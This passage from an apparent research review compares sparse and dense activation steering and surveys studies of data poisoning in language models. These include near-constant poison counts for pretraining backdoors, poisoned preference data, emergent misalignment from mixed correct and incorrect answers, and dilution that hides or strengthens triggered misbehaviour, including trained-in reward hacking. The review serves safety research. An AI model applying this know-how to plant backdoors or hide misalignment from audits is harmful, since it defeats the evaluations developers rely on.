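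No published study seems to have made this comparison for a random token gate. Eshraghi and colleagues compared their gates with dense steering at only one α. For toxicity on Gemma, they plotted effect and perplexity against α at p = 1, and against p at α = 35. These plots cover both sides of the comparison, but they did not match points with the same effect.

As α rose under dense steering, the effect levelled off and perplexity then climbed sharply. Slightly weaker dense steering might therefore lose little of the effect and avoid much of the damage, as sparse steering does, so the two could perform similarly.

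Under the quadratic rule for damage from small pushes, gating at frequency p and strength α does less damage than dense steering only if dense steering needs a strength above roughly √p × α to match its effect. At p = 0.5 and α = 35, this threshold is about 25. If dense steering at 20 reduced toxicity as much as gating by coin flip at 35, dense steering would be the better choice.

Under this rule, a constant product would count against gating, because dense steering would have the same effect at magnitude pα, which is always below √p × α. The case for sparse steering therefore depends on the product not being constant.

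The strength sweep by Zhu and Zhu comes closest to the missing experiment. On OLMo 3 7B, prefix steering made the model about as safe as full steering did and preserved more of its capability. But Zhu and Zhu tried strengths ten times apart, and only one of them, 0.1, falls between 0.05 and 0.5, the entire range that the study of passages from *Typhoon* searched on the same scale. If full steering works best at 0.3, Zhu and Zhu would have missed it.

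Prefix steering also changes which tokens are steered. Its advantage may come from the special influence of the opening tokens, in which case it provides little evidence about a random gate, which decides by coin flip whether to steer each token. A fair test would use one vector and layer, vary α in small steps for both methods, and include a random gate alongside the prefix.

### Gates with values between 0 and 1

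The separation between the two settings is clearest when a gate can only be open or closed. In Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, the gate is a small learned function that gives each token in the question a value between 0 and 1:

G = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the token's activation, w and b are learned parameters, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The push is G times a learned steering vector. Since a sigmoid never reaches 0, every token receives some push, and p is always 100% if every nonzero push counts.

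Suppose that the gate gives two tokens in ten the values 0.9 and 0.8, and the other eight 0.1. Counting only values above one half puts the frequency at 20%. A summary that needs no cut-off is

frequency = (average of G)² / (average of G²)

magnitude = (average of G²) / (average of G)

For this gate, the formulas give a frequency of 41% and a magnitude of 0.61 times the full vector. For a gate that applies strength α to a share p of tokens and nothing to the rest, they give exactly p and α. The product of frequency and magnitude is always the average push. An auditor with a log of the gate values could therefore still report both numbers, but the developer couldn't set them independently, because the same training determines both.

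The training penalties show how closely frequency and magnitude are tied. One penalty is meant to make the gate sparse and adds up its values on tokens from undesirable answers. Ten tokens at 0.2 give the same total as two tokens at 1, so by itself this penalty limits the average push but does not favour pushing fewer tokens. Another penalty adds up the squares of the values on tokens from desirable answers. Ten tokens at 0.2 then give 0.4 and two tokens at 1 give 2, so this penalty favours many small pushes over a few large ones.

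Nguyen and colleagues report that their learned gate reached 61.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, compared with 58.1% for steering all tokens, 56.1% for steering the last prompt token and 54.4% for steering random tokens. They conclude that choosing the right tokens matters more than choosing fewer. However, they don't say whether they matched steering strength across the methods. The comparison also seems to mix two models, because the unsteered accuracies are identical to those they give elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, while the accuracies for the learned gate are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B.

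Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, also remove the upper and lower limits, so their gate can compute a strength of any size, positive or negative, at every token and layer. Because this strength could shrink to almost nothing during training, they add a penalty for straying from the best constant strength. The method performed substantially worse without the penalty, but a very heavy penalty would turn it back into dense steering.

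In these experiments, the gate was active mainly at particular positions and layers. On all nine models, it scored 1.3 to 21.9 points higher than constant-strength steering on a combined measure of showing the target trait and answering the question. On two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge tests was 70.7% without steering, 68.1% with the gate and 62.3% with constant-strength steering.

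The gate therefore gave better control with smaller side effects than the best constant strength that Gurgurov and colleagues found, so its advantage doesn't depend on comparing the two at equal levels of control. But the gate was also trained on examples to vary the strength between tokens and between layers. The results don't show how much of the gain came from leaving some tokens almost untouched and how much from using a better strength for the others.

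## Share, count and rate: how much training data it takes

In training, "how often" can mean the share of the dataset that comes from one source, the number of examples from that source, or the number of those examples in each batch. These rise and fall together when the dataset and batch sizes are fixed. Most experiments fix both sizes and vary the share, so their results can't show which of the three produced the effect.

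The table gives an invented example in which share, count and rate do not all change together. In each run, a developer trains a model for one pass over a shuffled dataset that contains some poisoned examples.

| Run | Dataset size | Batch size | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples | Poisoned examples per batch | Steps with any poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 96 |
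| B | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 95 |
| C | 100,000 | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 956 |
| D | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 64 |

Run B has as many poisoned examples as run A, but they make up a tenth as large a share of the training data. Run C has the same share as run A but ten times as many poisoned examples. Run D matches run A on both, but its larger batches concentrate the poisoned examples in fewer training steps. Runs A, C and D would have the same effect if only the share mattered, while runs A, B and D would have the same effect if only the number mattered.

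The number of examples can also differ from the number of exposures, because developers often train on the same data several times. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) compared one pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean examples with ten passes over a tenth as many of each, which takes almost the same number of training steps. In this case, repeating examples worked nearly as well as using new ones. The rate of the trained-in behaviour averaged 84% after the single pass, and 72% and 77% in two sets of runs with repeated data.

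### A near-constant number of documents

The strongest evidence that the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

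The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600M model with the standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the 13B model. The share fell by a factor of more than 20, but the effect changed little.

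Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the standard amount of data. At each model size, a given number of documents had a similar effect across this fourfold range. The behaviour starts to appear somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but three document counts are too few to plot a dose-response curve or to tell whether it appears gradually or suddenly.

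To study the effect of the number per batch, the researchers resumed training a 6.9B model, this time with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into batches. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps to learn the behaviour. With 1,024 examples in a batch, 512 poisoned examples could fill half of one batch and affect one step, or about a tenth of each of five batches and affect five steps. This effect appeared only when batches contained many poisoned examples, which is unlikely when the poison is a tiny part of a large dataset.

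The results were similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

A likely reason is that the clean data never contradicts the poisoned data. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so every training example that does contain it shows the unwanted behaviour, however much clean text is added. The fine-tuning experiment also included one refusal of a harmful request for every poisoned example, so half of the harmful requests were poisoned regardless of the amount of unrelated clean data.

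*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its tests of Qwen 2.5 14B on medical data, the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with a trigger fell only from 22.8% to 18.5% when the proportion of benign data was raised from 0% to 100%.

The near-constant number may therefore not hold for behaviour without a trigger, where clean examples teach the model to do the opposite in the same situations. Writing gibberish and switching languages are also simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour, and the researchers' later fine-tuning removed the behaviours learned in pretraining.

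### The 5% figure for preference data

Earlier work usually reported the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied reinforcement learning from human preferences between answers. They relabelled some comparisons so that the reward model would prefer the harmful answer when a trigger word was present. In models of up to 13B parameters, they had to poison about 5% of the comparisons for the backdoor to survive the whole training process.

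The reward model was much easier to change. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons reduced its accuracy at recognising the safer answer when the trigger was present from 75% to 44%. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%, and poisoning more than 5% had little further effect. The second stage is harder to influence because the poisoned data supplies no answers there, so the language model has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reinforce them.

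But these experiments varied the share within one dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, where 5% is about 2,100 examples. They don't show that a dataset ten times larger would have needed 21,000. Rando and Tramèr also found that a smaller share was enough when they trained for more passes over the data. Extra passes increase the number of exposures without changing the share, so the share can't be the only thing that matters.

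### Facts that compete for space

The share matters most clearly when models learn facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed short biographies of invented people with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall details such as birthplaces. With 320,000 biographies, a 70M model remembered almost nothing when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A 410M model trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30%, but reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

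More training did not make up for a low share. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended training until the 70M model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the 410M model about 200 times, but accuracy was still near zero. At shares above 40%, the steps needed to reach a given accuracy were roughly proportional to one over the share, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, the steps needed grew much faster than this as the share fell.

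Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the overall loss most. A fact that appears rarely contributes little to the loss, so web text takes up the space instead. The researchers derive a threshold for how frequent a fact must be in the training data before a fully trained model learns it:

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(a + 1)

Here M is the model's capacity, and a describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. They estimated from the web-text losses that a + 1 was 1.28. The measured thresholds gave an exponent of 1.15, so a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

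The theory also predicts that discarding data can help, because at a fixed share, each biography appears more often when there are fewer of them. When the researchers kept 25% of the biographies, the 410M model's accuracy on the original set rose from near zero to 24%, so it had learned nearly all of those it saw. Keeping 56% gave 40% accuracy, but keeping slightly more, 62.5%, brought accuracy back to near zero.

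These results may explain why the number of documents required in pretraining is nearly constant. Souly and colleagues increased the data in proportion to model size, M. If the threshold frequency scales as M^-1.15 while the dataset grows as M, the threshold number scales as M^-0.15. From 600M to 13B parameters, the required number would drop by about a third, which a test of only three document counts could easily miss. Neither paper makes this calculation, and one result counts against the explanation. The theory implies that doubling the clean data at a fixed model size doubles the required number, but the tests on half and double the data found no such increase. Learning one simple response to a trigger may take too little capacity for this kind of competition to matter.

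In these experiments, changing the share of one kind of data in the training mix changes the model's behaviour abruptly at a threshold, which can be partly predicted from the model's size. The change may be less abrupt with realistic data. Wikipedia, for example, mixes simple facts with complex ideas, and each may have its own threshold.

### Damage to general quality

The effect of the share also depends on what researchers measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose. The relative rise approximately followed a power law, Cε^a. This curve is smooth and has no threshold, which suggests that the damage can be predicted from the share.

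But the exponent is hard to predict. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the corrupted share ε around a well-defined optimum, the damage should be proportional to ε² for small ε. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents, however, were not whole numbers. With an exponent of 1.5, halving the share would leave 35% of the damage. The exponents also drifted with model size and over the course of training, so a curve fitted at one checkpoint may be wrong at the next.

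For each model, the experiment compared runs with equal token budgets, so the number of corrupted tokens rose with their share, and the effects of count and share can't be separated. The share is a plausible cause here because the corruption has no trigger, so clean text trains the model away from the corrupted behaviour in the same contexts.

### Mixtures of correct and incorrect answers

Emergent misalignment is the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, varying the mix of correct and incorrect answers. They then asked the model questions unrelated to the training data, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that were malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

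Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75% insecure answers. In a dataset of 6,000 examples, those shares are 1,500 and 4,500. The threshold differed by a factor of three between two datasets of the same size, on the same model.

The model's activations changed at a lower share of incorrect training data than its answers did. Using a sparse autoencoder, Wang and colleagues had found a "toxic persona" feature that responds to text by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, although measured misalignment was still zero. An auditor with access to the activations could therefore detect the effect of incorrect data that a test of the model's answers would miss. Part of this difference may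 come from testing a limited number of answers. If one answer in a thousand were misaligned, a test of 1,000 answers would still find none in 37% of cases.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested five mixtures on GPT-4o, also with 6,000 examples each. The paper's written conclusions contradict one another. According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically damages performance in the subject but not moral alignment. According to the results section, the effect on both is insignificant, and according to the conclusion, both drop dramatically at 10%.

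The table in their appendix gives more useful figures. For models trained on obviously incorrect data, it shows the share of poor or dangerous answers to questions about the subject and the share of harmful answers to unrelated questions.

| Incorrect share | Poor or dangerous: code | Poor or dangerous: finance | Poor or dangerous: law | Harmful on unrelated questions: finance | Harmful on unrelated questions: law |
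|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 41% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 90% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Models trained on data that was up to 25% incorrect did about as well as the original GPT-4o, which gave poor or dangerous answers 4% of the time on code and never on finance or law. Performance fell as the incorrect share rose from 25% to 50%, and fell much faster after that. Harmful answers to unrelated questions appeared only at 75%, and the models trained on code gave none at any percentage.

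The threshold was even sharper for subtle errors. With 75% subtly wrong legal answers in the training data, the model gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions, but with 90%, 46.5% of its answers were harmful. Nearly all of the measured change occurred between these two shares, so the incorrect share doesn't work as a smooth control here. There were no mixtures between 75% and 90%, so the rate of harmful answers could either rise steeply or jump within that range.

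The appendix also has errors. Its misalignment table for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so there is no usable health curve to compare with the 25% threshold that Wang and colleagues found. A column of overall alignment scores contains zeros for models with almost perfect answers, so the table above uses the counts of poor and dangerous answers instead.

Even an exact count of harmful examples may be a poor measure of the dose, because some cause more misalignment than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the most influential examples also differ between models. Two datasets with 1,500 bad answers each could therefore cause quite different amounts of misalignment, and which one causes more could depend on the model.

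Generic test prompts can also miss the effect of a dose. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on data containing 10% to 30% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but their misalignment in fish-related contexts rose with the share of those recipes. *Homeopathic Learning* found that adding clean data can even strengthen an effect.

### Forecasting the outcome before training

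If developers could predict the effect of a mixture, they could choose the share without training a model at each setting. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well the data predicts the outcome. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and looked for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Half of the datasets were samples of real training data, and in some of these, bad examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the sample.

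A failure counted as emerging if fine-tuning made the model choose the misaligned answer more often on 200 multiple-choice questions. The increase had to be statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning usually causes in that model. The forecaster had to give the probability of this outcome for datasets it had not been fitted on and models more capable than those used to fit it.

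Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one in which it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers' best system reached 0.80. It uses one language model to inspect the dataset and another to rate how strongly the dataset pushes towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the failure emerged in other runs and how often the target model showed it before training.

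The system's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. Failures emerged in 22% of the test cases, so a constant forecast of 22% would have scored 0.173. The system removed about a quarter of that error. This is useful for deciding which datasets to inspect but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them.

The Brier score hardly changed as the share of sycophantic examples in the conversations rose from 0% to 50%. But the proportion of failures that emerged also rose only slightly over that range, which weakens the evidence that the effect of dose is predictable. The language model that rated the datasets also scored each one for dose, but the final system didn't use that score. The system forecasts whether a failure will pass a threshold, not the behaviour rate at a given share. Because every dataset had 1,000 examples, it also can't separate the effect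 of the share of sycophantic examples from the effect of their number.

It may be easier to predict where misalignment will appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data. Prompts closer to the centre produced more misaligned answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An auditor with the training data could use this distance to choose test prompts, which would help find narrow failures like the one in the fish-recipe experiment.

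### Mixing in data that protects

Developers can also choose a mixture to prevent harm. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) added safe examples during harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 models. In one set of runs with 1% safe data, 29.6% of answers to general questions were misaligned. The rate fell to 3.2% with 5% safe data, 1.2% with 20% and 0.7% with 50%. In another set, it fell from 26.8% with 1% safe data to 11.3% with 5% and 3.2% with 20%. In both sets, most of the reduction came from raising the share of safe data from 1% to 5%.

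The safe data limited the spread of the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning taught, but barely reduced the behaviour itself. In the first set of runs, misalignment on questions from the training domain fell only from 28% to 27% as the safe share rose from 1% to 50%.

These results look inconsistent with the GPT-4o mixtures, in which models trained with 10% correct answers still gave harmful answers to between 22% and 47% of unrelated questions in finance and law. One possible reason is that the correct answers there came from the same subject as the incorrect ones, while the safe data in the Qwen experiments could teach the model how to behave on general questions. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison can't establish the reason.

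*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared two kinds of protective data, benign instructions and "self-reports" (in which the model answers questions about itself), while fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences. The protective data made up between 1% and 33% of the training set. Self-reports reduced misalignment more than benign instructions, so the content of the protective data clearly matters. Self-reports also did better than inoculation prompting, which trains the model with an instruction that it is a malicious assistant and removes the instruction afterwards. But inoculation prompting adds no training data, whereas a one-third share of self-reports increases the dataset by half.

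When examples appear in training can matter more than their overall share of the data. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The good examples made up just over 2% of all the data in the two rounds of fine-tuning. Someone who knew only the overall mixture, and not that the good examples came last, would have expected a badly misaligned model.

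Old data can also protect a model against forgetting when it learns something new. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 410M model on a mixture of its original data and real Wikipedia biographies. They stopped training if the loss on the original data rose by 0.05, which corresponded to a drop of about 2% on general tests. With 20% biographies, the model reached this limit after 20 billion of the planned 32 billion tokens. With 10% or 15%, it learned the biographies slowly.

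To avoid this trade-off, the researchers kept biographies at a 10% share and added short versions containing only each person's name, birth date and occupation, so each fact appeared more often in the same number of tokens. Short versions equal to 10% of the original biographies' length doubled the frequency of each fact and quadrupled the number of facts learned. When they equalled 30% of that length, the frequency tripled and the number learned rose twentyfold, while the loss on the original data stayed within the limit.

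## When diluting bad data hides or strengthens its effect

Diluting bad data with clean data often reduces misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour can persist on prompts that resemble the bad examples. In some experiments, poisoned examples had almost no effect until researchers mixed them with clean ones. Both results depend mainly on whether the bad examples have a recognisable feature that the clean ones lack. If they do, the model can learn to misbehave only where that feature appears.

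### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

*Conditional misalignment*, published in April 2026, tested dilution with recipes. The researchers generated 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient or dangerous step, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. A 20% mixture can contain at most 750 poisonous recipes unless it repeats safe ones.

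They then asked each model eight general questions and a version of each with a fish or sea theme. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when asked about a seafood dinner party with historical figures. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these three questions. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question, so 1.4% is only one or two answers, and the three rates don't show the average across all eight questions. GPT-4o also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, so this broader test would not have revealed the problem either.

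On the sea-themed questions, misalignment rose with the share of poisonous data in both models and was more pronounced in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any share, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several of them even at 10%. GPT-4o's rate on ordinary questions was near zero at that share. Dilution therefore hid the effect almost completely in GPT-4o but only partly in GPT-4.1.

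In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with helpful chat answers, which look nothing like code. They tested the models with and without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) with instructions to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure share | Misaligned, no system prompt | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
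| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt by only about a tenth, and even a 5% share left some misalignment. Ordinary questions would give a very different dose-response curve. In the study that introduced emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to about 20% of ordinary questions. Compared with that figure, nearly all of the change on ordinary questions happens between 90% and 100% insecure code, while most of the change under the coding prompt happens below a 20% share.

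The average also hides differences between the curves for individual questions. When GPT-4o had to name one wish, a larger share of insecure code in its training data did not always produce more misalignment under the coding prompt. This is probably not due to chance, because the researchers trained six models at each of three shares and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap.

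DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same overall pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner, which many users might make without thinking about security.

Training on the benign data afterwards removed far more of the hidden effect than mixing it in. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign chats, 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned, compared with the 22.3% in the table. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that most of the apparent rapid realignment in their experiments disappeared after they controlled for differences in response length, which is a reason for caution about such recoveries.

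Other features of the test affect the measured rates. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that longer test prompts substantially changed the amount of misalignment detected in two Qwen 2.5 models. No single property of the benign data explained when mixing it in worked, and much of the disagreement between results came from the evaluation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that rates depend on the questions, judge and thresholds chosen, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A rate of zero at a given share of bad data therefore applies only to the test that produced it.

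### Clean data that activates the poison

Dilution can also create an effect that the poisoned data didn't have on its own. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned examples that create a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) only when combined with clean data. They describe these examples in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a November post accompanying the paper *Homeopathic Learning*.

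The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a trait to a "student" through data that doesn't visibly show it. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German. It continued lists of numbers for users called Michael, and the researchers kept 5,000 answers that contained only numbers. The student was the same model without the instruction. After ten training passes over these answers, it never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael.

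The researchers then added lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean examples, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. The number of poisoned examples stayed the same, but their share of the data fell from 100% to 4.8%.

A larger dataset also takes more training steps, which could have caused the increase. To check this, the researchers trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for 8,210 steps, the same number as for the largest mixture, and the rate stayed at zero. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples for 7,820 steps gave a rate of at most 4%. The extra steps therefore don't explain the result with the most clean data, but they could affect the shape of the curve at intermediate amounts, where the researchers didn't repeat the control.

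They also kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers rose from 0% with no poison to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were. The location of the peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate was 36.7% at a 30% share and peaked at 46% at a 35% share. But the rate rose and then fell in both sets, so cutting the poisoned share from 100% to 30% would have made the behaviour much more common.

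Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, showed the same rise and fall with 30,000 examples. When trained on 100,000 examples, all of them poisoned, it did learn the behaviour and answered Michael in German 74% of the time in one run. Whether a fully poisoned dataset fails to teach the behaviour therefore depends on the model and the size of the dataset.

### Reward hacking, bird names and digits

Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, so the result might have been specific to that setting. The researchers therefore tested three other settings.

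The experiment most relevant to safety uses reward hacking. The poisoned examples were answers that exploited a stated scoring rule, such as a definition stuffed with keywords because the user had said it would be scored on keyword density. The system prompt for these examples told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. This is a form of inoculation prompting, which is intended to prevent the behaviour when the prompt doesn't request it. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt.

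The model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 4.3% before training. With 20% poisoned examples, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the assistant prompt, the latter about the same as before training. Every training set had 970 examples, so all the runs took the same number of steps. The 20% mixture contained only 194 poisoned examples, a fifth as many as the fully poisoned set, yet its rate under the inoculation prompt was more than twice as high.

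The reported rates come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, which raises them slightly. Students trained only on clean data scored 5.4% by the same method, so choosing the best checkpoint can't account for the 15.7% rate. The trigger also didn't have to match exactly. A system prompt with similar wording but no mention of grading produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model.

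In another test, the poisoned examples were requests for a bird's name answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The clean examples used names from the same book that are still in use. The trait was a 19th-century persona, which appeared when a user called Michael asked about unrelated subjects such as energy or immigration.

The last test used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In the poisoned images, the digits 0 to 4 had a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The researchers measured how often the network misread other digits as 7 when they had the patch. The table shows the results of adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones.

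| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Rate without clean data | Clean examples added | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Patched digits read as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

The persona rates are probably too high, because the judging model was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that the model had counted as showing the persona, only 55.5% showed a coherent one. The digit experiment didn't rely on a judge. It fixed the number of training steps, so adding clean digits cut how often the network trained on each poisoned digit from about 38 times to about 8, yet the effect grew sixfold.

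### The trigger and the choice of clean data

The trigger was essential in the German experiment. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate fell to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

To strengthen the poison's effect, the clean data also had to resemble it. In the reward-hacking experiment, where the poisoned share was held at 20%, the rate of misaligned answers was 15.7% with the original clean data, 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding instructions and 7.6% with science and logic questions. With mathematics problems it was 6%, no higher than with poison alone. In the German experiment, general instructions had no effect when they replaced all the clean number lists. When they replaced half, the rate fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on which model had written the answers.

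Another experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* shows why the same dilution can either remove an effect or hide it. The poisoned examples gave risky financial advice, and training on these examples alone makes Qwen3-8B misaligned. The clean examples were general instructions, and the trigger was a system prompt calling the model a malicious, evil assistant. Before training, 4.8% of the model's answers counted as misaligned.

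| Poisoned examples | Trigger in training | Clean examples | Misaligned with trigger | Misaligned without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | No | 0 | not tested | 19.0% to 25.0% |
| 1,500 | No | 30,000 | not tested | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| 1,500 | Yes | 30,000 | 49.4% to 54.2% | 3.3% to 5.4% |

Dilution brought the rate of misaligned answers on ordinary prompts back to about where it was before training, whether or not the bad data contained a trigger. But the model trained with a trigger still gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger appeared, so testing on ordinary prompts alone wouldn't distinguish the two diluted models. Each row had only two runs, but the difference is far larger than the spread between them.

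A behaviour can become conditional without clean data. In a separate set of runs with a lower learning rate, the researchers trained the model only on 6,000 examples of risky advice, all with the malicious prompt. It gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with the prompt and 11.3% without it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* also tested harmful data with triggers and no benign data, and found that the triggers alone could contain the misalignment. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found more broadly, across seven experimental setups, that models often learn to link a trait to patterns in the training prompts. A change in those patterns between training and testing can then look like a change in the trait.

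### A regression model of the effect

In the German experiment, every poisoned example contained both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. The data couldn't show which of the two should trigger German, so the student had to associate German partly with each. The researchers model this with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients.

Let θ be the full strength of the trait, T the part credited to the task and G the part credited to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, the student chooses T and G to minimise

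n_p·(θ − T − G)² + (a + q·n_c)·T² + c·G²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants a and c set the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers assume that c is much larger than a because a name is a small feature of the prompt, so the model must change more to attach a trait to it. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, so it adds to the penalty on T.

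Setting the derivatives to zero gives the share of the trait credited to the trigger, L = G/θ:

L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The researchers plot the formula with the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500. With poisoned data only, the penalty for crediting the trigger is 30 times the penalty for crediting the task, so the task gets 30 times as much credit. The trait then stays hidden, because an ordinary chat question contains the name but not the task. The table gives L for 5,000 poisoned examples and closely matching clean data (q = 1).

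| Clean examples | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |

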